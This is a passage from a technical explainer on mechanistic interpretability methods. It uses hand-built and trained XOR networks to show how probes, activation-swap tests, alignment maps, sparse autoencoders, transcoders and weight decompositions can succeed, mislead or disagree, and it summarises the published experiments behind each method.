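In one experiment, a network had two tasks, one that depended on a and b and another that depended on a and c. While the network was doing the first task, linear probes could read the remainders of a and b, which it needed, but not the remainder of c. A non-linear probe reliably read all three.

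In another experiment, the linear probe also failed to show which features the network computes. The network computed (a² + b) mod 113, which requires a² but not b², yet linear and non-linear probes both recovered b² with 100% accuracy. The reason is the same as for circuit A on the corners. The network represents each number by its own vector, so a linear probe can assign any value to each b. The probes also recovered a² almost from the start of training, long before the network gave correct answers on new inputs.

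Lepori and colleagues' alternative, circuit probing, restricts the probe by freezing the network's weights and training only a mask that switches some neurons off. The mask is trained to make the remaining neurons give similar outputs when the variable has the same value and different outputs otherwise. A simple classifier then sees one example output for each value and labels new outputs by the nearest example. Its accuracy for b² was 54.9%, where chance is 50% because two values of b usually share a square and the classifier has seen one of them. For a², accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network reached near-perfect accuracy on new inputs only around epoch 17,500.

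The method would also distinguish the two hand-built controls on the four corners, if the mask acts on the four hidden neurons. In the positive control, with all neurons on, m is 1 for both corners where the signs agree and −1 for both where they differ. In the negative control, the two neurons for agreeing signs push m in opposite directions, as do the two for differing signs. Whichever neurons the mask removes, each label has one corner where m is at or above zero and one where it is at or below zero, so no threshold on m separates the labels.

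Switching off the neurons that circuit probing had selected for b² destroyed the arithmetic network's performance, even though the network did not use b². A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a variable unless the classifier has first succeeded. Lepori and colleagues also warn that the method cannot yet show that a computation is absent from a real model.

### Geometry and transfer

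More recent proposals still use a linear probe but don't rely on accuracy alone. Kutluozen and colleagues measure reverse predictivity, the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the feature explains. In their simulation with 1,024 neurons, it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.78 for networks trained without it. For random networks, it levelled off near 0.2. A linear readout scored nearly perfectly on all three kinds of network.

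On the four corners, this measure gives the XOR in circuit A the same score as x₁ and x₂. At each corner, a different neuron has an activation of 2 and the other three have 0. The total variance is 3, and x₁, x₂ and the XOR each account for 1, so each scores one third, although the output depends only on the XOR. A low score also doesn't rule out a useful feature, because a feature the output depends on can explain little of a layer's variance.

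Kutluozen and colleagues also train a probe under one condition and test it under another. An XOR version would fit the probe only on corners where x₁ = +1, and test it where x₁ = −1. If the probe's weights start at zero, the results follow from the circuits:

| Where the probe reads | Best linear probe on all four corners | Fitted at x₁ = +1, tested at x₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 75% | 0% |
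| Four neurons of circuit A | 100% | 50% |
| m in the positive control | 100% | 100% |
| m in the negative control | 50% | 50% |

A probe on the inputs learns to follow x₂, which is correct when x₁ is positive and wrong when x₁ is negative. In circuit A, the two neurons that matter in the test were inactive during fitting, so their probe weights are still zero. Only the single number m, which contains the complete XOR, transfers perfectly. This test can therefore distinguish a layer that contains the ingredients of the XOR from one that contains the finished feature. However, it needs narrow layers, because very wide random networks also transferred well in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues.

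### What a pass and a fail each license

If a probe reads the XOR from a trained layer on fresh data, and is clearly more accurate than both the linear baseline and probes on random networks of the same shape, the experimenter can conclude that training made the XOR easier to read at that layer. Later layers may still not use it, as circuit A with altered output weights showed.

*Excess Separability* (2026), summarising earlier work on probes, calls a probe's failure to find a feature weak evidence that the feature is absent, since it shows only that the feature is not linearly readable at the chosen place. Circuit C, for example, computes the XOR perfectly, but with Gaussian inputs no probe of any kind can exceed 75% accuracy on its two hidden neurons. When both neurons are on, their values determine x₁ and x₂, and therefore the label. When only one is on, the best guess is right 75% of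 the time, and when neither is on, it is right half the time. The four on/off combinations are equally likely, so the average is 75%. Adding the skip term to the recorded activations raises the linear probe's accuracy to 100%, so an experimenter should record everything that the next layer receives.

A linear probe can also miss features in a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million features of which 100 are active at a time, non-linear methods can recover the features from about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. A linear probe may therefore fail on a feature that a layer with 4,096 dimensions encodes.

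A failure can also be the correct result, as it would be for the two-detector network. It is evidence against the probe only where the XOR must pass through a known point, such as m in the positive control.

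## Swapping activations to test whether the feature is used

A probe can read the XOR from a layer even if later layers don't use it. To find out whether they do, an experimenter has to change the feature inside the running network and see how the output responds. The usual method is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records its activations, then runs it on a second input, the base, replacing some of the base's activations with those from the source. The remaining layers compute an output from this mixture.

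The hypothesis is an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and it predicts the output of every such swap. If part of a layer stores the XOR of x₁ and x₂, swapping that part should produce the output that the algorithm gives when its XOR variable takes its value from the source input and everything else takes its value from the base input. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction.

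### Circuit A, swapped by hand

The base input is (1, 1) and the source input is (−1, 1). They differ only in x₁, and the label changes from +1 for the base to −1 for the source. The four hidden neurons of circuit A have activations (2, 0, 0, 0) for the base and (0, 0, 0, 2) for the source.

The value of x₁ is perfectly readable from this layer. With weights d = (1, −1, 1, −1), the weighted sum of the activations is 2x₁ for every input, so it is 2 for the base and −2 for the source. Swapping along d means giving the base's hidden state the source's value of this sum and leaving everything perpendicular to d alone:

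h_new = h_base + [(d·h_source − d·h_base) / (d·d)] · d = (2, 0, 0, 0) − (1, −1, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −1, 1).

A probe on the new state reads x₁ = −1. But circuit A's output weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the output is ½(1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, the same as before. Swapping along the XOR direction (1, 1, −1, −1) instead does flip the output:

| Part swapped | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
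| Direction of x₁, (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 |
| Direction of the XOR, (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Whole hidden state | (0, 0, 0, 2) | −1 |

The first layer depends on x₁, since computing the XOR requires x₁. But the output neuron adds up the activations along the XOR direction, which is perpendicular to the x₁ direction, so changes along the x₁ direction cannot affect the output.

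A swap that does nothing can still have an IIA well above zero, so low values need careful interpretation. Suppose the hypothesis is that the layer stores x₁ and the network multiplies it by x₂ afterwards. Over all sixteen pairs of corners, the swap along d never changes the output, but the prediction is still right for the half of the pairs in which base and source have the same x₁, so the IIA is 50%. In the positive control, where the label is +1 only if x₁ and x₂ agree and x₃ is positive, a swap that does nothing has an IIA of 75%, because a negative x₃ determines the output regardless of the XOR.

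A high IIA can be uninformative too. In any network with one hidden layer and no skip connection, swapping activations along the direction of the output weights gives exactly the network's output for the source input. If the network is accurate, the IIA for the XOR is therefore 100%, even if the hidden weights are random.

The two hand-built controls avoid this problem because further computation follows the four neurons. With (2, 1, 3) as the base and (2, −1, 3) as the source, swapping along the XOR direction changes the four activations in both networks from (3, 0, 1, 0) to (2, −1, 2, 1). The positive control's output changes from 1 to −1, as predicted, while the negative control's stays at 2, although no first-layer probe could tell the two networks apart.

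### Learning which direction to swap

We could find the right direction for circuit A from its weights. The right direction in a trained network is usually unknown, and researchers at first tried groups of whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction by gradient descent.

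DAS multiplies a layer's activations by a rotation matrix, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back before the rest of the network runs. Training adjusts the matrix to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

Circuit A has a simple rotation. Each of the four new coordinates is a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights of ½ or −½ whose signs follow the pattern of x₁, x₂, the XOR or "all positive". The coordinates then equal x₁, x₂, the output f and max(|x₁|, |x₂|), respectively. No single neuron equals any of the four, so a search over whole neurons would not find them.

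Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on hierarchical equality. This is the task of the four-input equality network described earlier, but each input is now a random vector of four numbers. Given w, x, y and z, the network has to decide whether

(w = x) = (y = z),

that is, whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. The label is the negation of the XOR of two equality judgements. Unlike the sign task, this one has natural intermediate variables. A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned it perfectly.

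The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, under three hypotheses about what the layer stores. The last two rows restrict the first hypothesis to whole neurons.

| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality judgements, DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality judgement only, DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
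| Both judgements, brute-force search over neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Both judgements, neurons closest to the DAS solution | 73% | 56% | 48% |

In the first layer, the rotated coordinates behave exactly as the two-step algorithm predicts, though no group of neurons does. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on the data they used to train the rotation, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The figures drop after layer 1, possibly because the network has merged the two judgements into the final answer by then, or because it stores them in a form that a rotation can't separate.

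They also tested whether the coordinates for "w equals x" store the result of the comparison or only the identities of the objects compared. They trained a second rotation within those coordinates to look for the identity of w. Its IIA was 51%, so they found no sign that the coordinates store object identities.

The same check gave a different result for a BERT model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reverses the answer, so the label is also an XOR of the negation and the relation between the two words. DAS found the word relation in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%, but a second rotation split those coordinates into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 98%. A layer can therefore have a perfect IIA for a relation when it only stores both words and later layers compare them.

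Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks to see whether it would find structure where there is none. In small networks, it could not raise the IIA above chance, but the IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 inputs. They conclude that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The result also means that a high IIA in a wide layer needs to be compared with a random-network baseline, as a probe's accuracy does.

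In a trained network, there is no independently known alignment to check DAS against. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network whose weights are set by hand to implement the hierarchical equality algorithm, so the correct alignment is known. The network represents each object as a pair of neurons with random activations.

### A feature stored as an XOR

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle in 2026 in which a feature was hidden behind an XOR. A small five-layer network took sentence embeddings as input and predicted eight yes-or-no features of each sentence. Solvers had to find the one feature that was not linearly readable at the second hidden layer.

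The feature was whether the sentence concerned a country. Linear probes detected it with 99% accuracy at the first hidden layer, 43% at the second and 96% at the third, while accuracy for all other features stayed above 97% at the second layer. A non-linear probe on the second layer still reached 96%, so that layer still encoded the feature. The network had combined "country" with another feature, "food", in an XOR. When solvers multiplied the position along one axis by the sign of the food feature, a linear probe could detect country again, with 93% accuracy. DAS then isolated a single non-linear coordinate for country, and swapping that coordinate flipped the network's output.

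A simplified version shows why the coordinate had to be non-linear. Let country be c and food be g, each +1 or −1, and let the layer store g and the product p = c·g. Later layers recover country as p·g. If we swap in only p from a source sentence with values c′ and g′, the later layers compute c′·g′·g, which is the source's country if both sentences have the same food value and its opposite if they don't. Over random pairs, the IIA is 50%. If we swap both p and g, country transfers correctly, but so does food. To change only country, we have to compute p·g, replace it with c′, and convert back to p = c′·g.

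The network in this puzzle uses the XOR to store the country feature, whereas circuit A computes the XOR itself. The swap shows that the second layer still held the country feature in a form that affected the output, even though a linear probe at chance would have suggested that the layer had discarded it. It is less clear how much a successful swap proves in general when the alignment map can multiply its inputs.

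### Maps that do the network's work

Circuit A shows how a non-linear alignment map can give a misleading result. We saw that its output does not depend on the x₁ direction. Suppose we keep the rotated coordinates x₁, x₂ and f, but replace f with the product f·x₂. On the four corners this product equals x₁, and multiplying by x₂ again recovers f. If we swap in f·x₂ from a source whose first input is x₁′, converting back gives f = x₁′·x₂, so the network outputs x₁′·x₂. An algorithm that stores x₁ in the hidden layer and multiplies it by x₂ later would give the same output, so the IIA is 100% for all sixteen pairs. But the alignment map did the multiplication, since only a weighted sum follows the hidden layer and the network cannot multiply there.

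A linear map cannot produce this result. Under the algorithm, swapping activations between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should lower the output from +1 to −1 in both directions. With a linear map, the two swaps would change the output by equal and opposite amounts, so at most one could lower it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. With unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

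- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. If the remaining layers can produce every output, the map can convert the swapped variables back into activations from which those layers produce whatever the algorithm predicts. Constructing such a map requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

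The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tested whether training finds one. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map: single neurons, rotations, and invertible neural networks. With rotations, they reproduced the drop in IIA after the first layer. With invertible networks, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The two equality judgements had therefore appeared to be located in layer 1 partly because the search was limited to linear representations. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA.

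Sutter and colleagues found the same in language models, on a task called indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one of them gave something to the other, but stops before the recipient's name, which the model must supply. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with them too. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size.

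The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint before and after that, so its IIA could not be used to tell whether the model had learned the task. A linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument, and a linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

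One of their checks did expose the empty alignments. The IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. A map that has memorised how to steer the output for particular names does not work for new ones.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough for a computer to try them all. The main example is an XOR network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained on inputs of 0 and 1 with a little noise.

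The first search starts from the network and looks for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections. A circuit is perfect if it classifies every validation input correctly when run without the rest of the network. The search found 85 perfect circuits. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543.

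The second search starts from an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%. There are 56 ways to write XOR as a formula of AND, OR and negation with at most three levels, and the experimenters tried two of them on this network. They found the 159 perfect minimal mappings mentioned at the start, which include mappings for both algorithms. So neither the algorithm nor its location is unique, even under the strictest causal score.

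The study lists some labellings in full for a second XOR network of the same size, and many of them arise because the same neuron can fit more than one label. One first-layer neuron is labelled NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) if the threshold is −0.003, and NOR (true only if both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. Both labels fit because the neuron's activation has three levels. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, in the middle when only one is, and highest when neither is. Another neuron in the same layer has the same two possible labels, so in some explanations the first neuron is the NAND and the second the NOR, while in others they are swapped.

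These explanations contradict each other as Boolean circuits, but a description that allowed three values could cover both labellings by representing each neuron's activation as the number of inputs that are 1. Forcing graded activations into yes-or-no gates therefore explains part of why there are multiple explanations, but not all of it, because the 85 circuits also differ in which neurons they contain.

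The study then varied the network and the task:

| Change | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Width of both hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms |
| Training on up to six logic gates at once, at width 3 | Falls significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that |
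| Lower training loss or noisier inputs | Can change the counts, but unlikely to remove the problem |

The medians exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation. For the larger networks, the circuit search covered only circuits that omit at least 30% of the components, so the true numbers are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

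The decrease with more tasks makes sense, because a network that must compute several functions with the same few neurons has less spare capacity. This suggests that a network trained only on XOR may be an unusually ambiguous case. Real models perform many tasks but also have far more neurons, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

As a step towards larger models, the study trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. The network had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and then the output. An exhaustive search was feasible only from the first three-neuron layer onwards, where it found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if the earlier part has one. A larger network trained on real images can therefore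 have the same ambiguity, although the search covered only a handful of neurons.

### Dormant pathways

All these results are counts of explanations that pass the swap test. Researchers also dispute whether passing the test shows how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping along a learned direction can create an effect absent from ordinary runs.

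The trick combines a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between inputs but which has no influence on the output, with a dormant direction, which would influence the output but along which activations never differ. Swapping activations along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping along a direction halfway between them does, because the differences along the disconnected direction then push activations along the dormant one.

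It is easy to build an XOR example. Take the first layer of circuit A with the output weights ½, −½, ½ and −½, so that the network outputs x₁ and ignores the XOR. Add a fifth neuron that is off for every input, with an output weight of 2. The XOR direction is now disconnected and the fifth neuron is dormant. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (1, −1), and swap along (½, ½, −½, −½, 1), which combines the two:

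| Part swapped | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The combined direction | (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1) | −1 |
| Everything except that direction | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 1) | 3 |
| Whole hidden state | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 1 |

The swap flips the output even though the network never uses the XOR. For any base input with x₂ = 1, the output changes exactly as if the network computed x₁ by multiplying the XOR by x₂. Swapping the whole state has no effect, because the rest of the state changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction.

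Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in a layer where earlier work had found no important contribution. They then measured how far a swap along this direction moved the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one, where 100% means the model is on average indifferent between the two.

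| Part swapped | Shift of preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of layer 8, all | −8% | 0.0% |
| Hidden neurons of layer 8, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, all | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

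Swapping activations along the direction among the hidden neurons has a sizeable effect, although swapping the full set of neurons does not. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation. They expect the illusion to be common among hidden neurons. In GPT-2 Small, each layer of hidden neurons passes 3,072 activations through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected.

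Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x to the output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, yet swapping activations along the sum of their directions also changes the output to the source's value. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, the swap gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

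Wu and colleagues apply the proposed test for an illusion to the third neuron instead. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5, so 80% of the effect is lost. By this test, the direction that everyone accepts as genuine is also an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, and that this variation is a property of the network's geometry.

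They also dispute the GPT-2 result. GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they think an IIA of at most 4.2% indicates a failure to find any relevant structure. In other work they routinely saw far higher values, around 85% in one case. But Makelov and colleagues chose a graded measure because several components often share a task in a language model. Three components that each shift the preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

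The objection based on the toy network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that rotating the three hidden neurons swaps the roles of the genuine and illusory directions, so the labels are arbitrary in that example. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. The disconnected part alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a direction is genuine. The contrast between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole set of neurons is harder to dismiss.

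Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) base a general check on this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Swapping the whole state at a location involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, as long as the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, as in the XOR example, where effects of −2 and +2 add up to zero.

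Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of the whole-state swap. The cause is mainly the training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the output moves further in the desired direction, so training favours directions that overshoot. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, making its target the effect of replacing the whole input. This reduced the effect just before the output from far above that target to close to it. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful overshoots, since it produces a shift of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the full swap. An overshoot does not prove that a direction is spurious, but it means that a larger effect can't be taken as better evidence.

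### Replies to the problem of too many explanations

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. On this view, the success of a swap along the learned direction in changing the output as intended supports DAS in the dispute over dormant pathways, however the change comes about. Physics also has pairs of theories, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, that describe different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

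This view is useful for steering a model but not for the XOR test, which checks whether a tool can distinguish a network that computes the XOR midway from one that doesn't. If the tool finds a perfect alignment in both, it hasn't distinguished them, even though each alignment allows some control.

In the exhaustive searches, choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. One extra neuron is also a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

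Another reply is to restrict the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the feature is linearly represented, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. In the BlueDot puzzle, however, a linear swap would have missed the country feature. A workable compromise is to allow one specific non-linear step, such as the product with food, and to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The same map should also fail on untrained networks of the same shape.

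*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the data are too weak to distinguish the candidates. Narrowing the class of candidates reduces this problem. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. This requires a richer set of interventions, because more data of the same kind or a simpler map will not help. For example, suppose a network contains two copies of circuit A and outputs +1 when their average is positive. Swapping the XOR in one copy puts the average at the threshold, while swapping it in both copies flips the output.

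Causal abstraction, the theory from which IIA derives, requires the algorithm to cover all of the network's states, but in practice IIA examines only the chosen ones. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests a stricter standard, under which researchers would also have to show by intervention that the components an explanation leaves out make no difference. In the network with the dormant neuron, the false explanation fails this test, because swapping everything except the supposed XOR direction changes the output from 1 to 3. In circuit A, swapping everything except the true XOR direction does not change the output.

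## What sparse dictionaries and weight decompositions recover

Probes and swaps test a hypothesis that the experimenter supplies. Other tools start without a hypothesis and break a network into many small parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. The experimenter then works out what each part does. Sparse autoencoders break up a layer's activations, transcoders break up its input-output function, and parameter decomposition breaks up the network's weights.

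### What each tool should find in circuit A

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a layer's activations through a wide hidden layer whose units, called latents, are mostly zero. Each active latent adds a fixed direction to the copy, and these directions form a dictionary. In circuit A, two of the four neurons are active for almost every input, one for x₁ + x₂ or its negative and one for x₁ − x₂ or its negative. A dictionary with one latent per neuron reproduces these activations exactly. None of its latents is the XOR, so an experimenter who expects an XOR latent would wrongly count a correct dictionary as a failure. Any tool that uses only activations, including the autoencoder, gives the same result if we change the output weights so that the network outputs x₁.

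A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts its output, again through sparse latents. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) puts the contrast, autoencoders reconstruct activations, while transcoders imitate what a layer does. For circuit A, the correct transcoder has the circuit's four neurons as latents, with output weights ½, ½, −½ and −½. But other transcoders fit too. On the four corners, the function

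−1 + 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 2·relu(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

gives the right output everywhere. It has one active latent when the signs agree and none when they differ, whereas circuit A has one active neuron at every corner. A penalty on active latents therefore favours the wrong mechanism. At (5, −1) it outputs 5, while circuit A outputs −1.

Continuous inputs rule out that function, but not circuit C. A transcoder with a skip connection could reproduce circuit A's output exactly for every input and still describe a different circuit, by using C's two latents, of which only one is active on average.

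Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. The four output weights of circuit A form a single part, which reads the hidden layer along the XOR direction. If we change these weights so that the network outputs x₁, the part reads along the x₁ direction instead. A correct weight decomposition therefore distinguishes two networks that a sparse autoencoder cannot. The first-layer weights have several reasonable decompositions.

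Few of the published tests use XOR itself:

| Task | What the network computes | Relation to XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Two XORs and an AND | (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) | Contains XOR as an intermediate feature |
| Absolute value | \|xᵢ\| for each input | Relative: circuit A is half the difference of two absolute values |
| OR of ANDs | For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) | Relative: XOR has this form if negation is allowed |
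| AND of pairs | xᵢ AND xⱼ for every pair | Relative: XOR is x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND for inputs of 0 and 1 |
| Toy model of superposition | A copy of its inputs, through a narrow layer | None |
| Compressed computation | relu(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs | None: no target combines two inputs |

For inputs of 0 and 1, XOR equals |x₁ − x₂|, as in the comparing circuit described earlier. The pairwise task comes from *Compressed Computation* (2025), and its target differs from that of the model of the same name in the last row. A linear readout can also recover XOR from the pairwise task's network, but only with larger weights.

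### The absolute value and a repeated data point

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates the problem with transcoders using the absolute value function. The target layer computes |xᵢ| for each input with two neurons, as relu(xᵢ) + relu(−xᵢ). Each input is either zero or drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly.

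Olah then mixes in one example, p, again and again. It has the value 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder develops a latent that detects p as a whole and outputs all of it:

p · relu(λ p·x − b).

For instance, with λ = 1 and b = 2, this latent equals 3 − 2 = 1 at p and is off when only one of the three coordinates is active. The target layer treats every coordinate separately, so it contains nothing like this latent. The transcoder's latents for the three coordinates also change direction, so that they are off at p.

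This failure occurs only if the training data contains a repeated point and the training objective penalises active latents. Together, these conditions make memorisation worthwhile because one latent can replace three whenever p appears. When Olah varied both settings, their product determined whether such latents formed.

A small hand-made version shows how errors arise on other inputs. Suppose the latent for x₁ is relu(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and the latents for x₂ and x₃ have the same form. All three are off at p, where the memorising latent supplies the output. The transcoder is also correct at (1, 0, 0), but at (1, 1, 0) it outputs (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

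The four-corner XOR task is a poor test of transcoders because its inputs are all repeats of the same four points. Sampling inputs from the square or a Gaussian avoids this problem.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, the target's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent's Jacobian, with λ = 1, has ones in all nine places. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss penalises this mismatch. Computing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent, though some of the other latents stayed slightly rotated.

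Olah has low confidence in all of this and names two difficulties. A transcoder can imitate the right Jacobian with latents that have large weights but are barely active. And in a real model, where features share neurons, part of the Jacobian is only a by-product of that sharing, and a transcoder shouldn't copy that part. A penalty on Jacobian differences also can't distinguish circuit A from circuit C, because they compute the same function and their Jacobians therefore agree wherever they are defined.

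### Cross-layer transcoders on a real XOR

Researchers who trace computations through a language model often use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer but can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a hand-built network that computes XOR as an intermediate step. The inputs a, b, c and d are each −1 or +1. Two of the four neurons in the first layer compare a with b. One computes relu(a − b − 1), and the other computes the same expression with a and b swapped. One of them equals 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when a and b match. The remaining two neurons do the same for c and d. The neuron in the second layer adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is on only when both pairs differ.

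The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all sixteen inputs, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Instead, four first-layer latents each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder still contains the XORs, but its answer doesn't depend on them, whereas the real network's second layer computes the answer from them.

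The sparsity penalty is again the cause, because activating another second-layer latent increases the penalty more than giving an active first-layer latent an extra set of output weights. The real network and the tool's version of it differ in the same way as the positive control described earlier and the two-detector network, which gives the same labels without computing the XOR as an intermediate step. A tool that converts the first kind of network into the second cannot be used to check for an intermediate XOR. Checking outputs on the sixteen inputs doesn't reveal the error, but cutting the connection between the two layers does, since the real network then fails.

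### Reading the logic from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) analyze the weights directly, without training a second network. They sort weights and biases into positive, negative and zero, then look for patterns. Their theory is that a network assigns each feature a small set of neurons, called its code, and sends all the inputs the feature needs to those neurons. To compute x₃ AND x₆, for example, neurons 4 and 10 might both receive x₃ and x₆ with positive weights, and each would compute relu(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The columns for x₃ and x₆ in the weight matrix would then share a pattern of positive entries at neurons 4 and 10. Codes for different features can share neurons as long as the overlap is small.

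The idea comes from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), which gave a hand-built theoretical construction for computing many ANDs at once with few neurons. Adler and colleagues later found that training produces similar codes in networks trained on ORs of ANDs, with and without negated inputs, on plain ORs, and on a one-dimensional version of a vision task. A network trained on ANDs of ORs had learned the negated problem, which is an OR of ANDs. The code patterns occurred much more often than in random weights and emerged gradually during training. Accuracy broke down when the formulas grew too large for the codes to fit.

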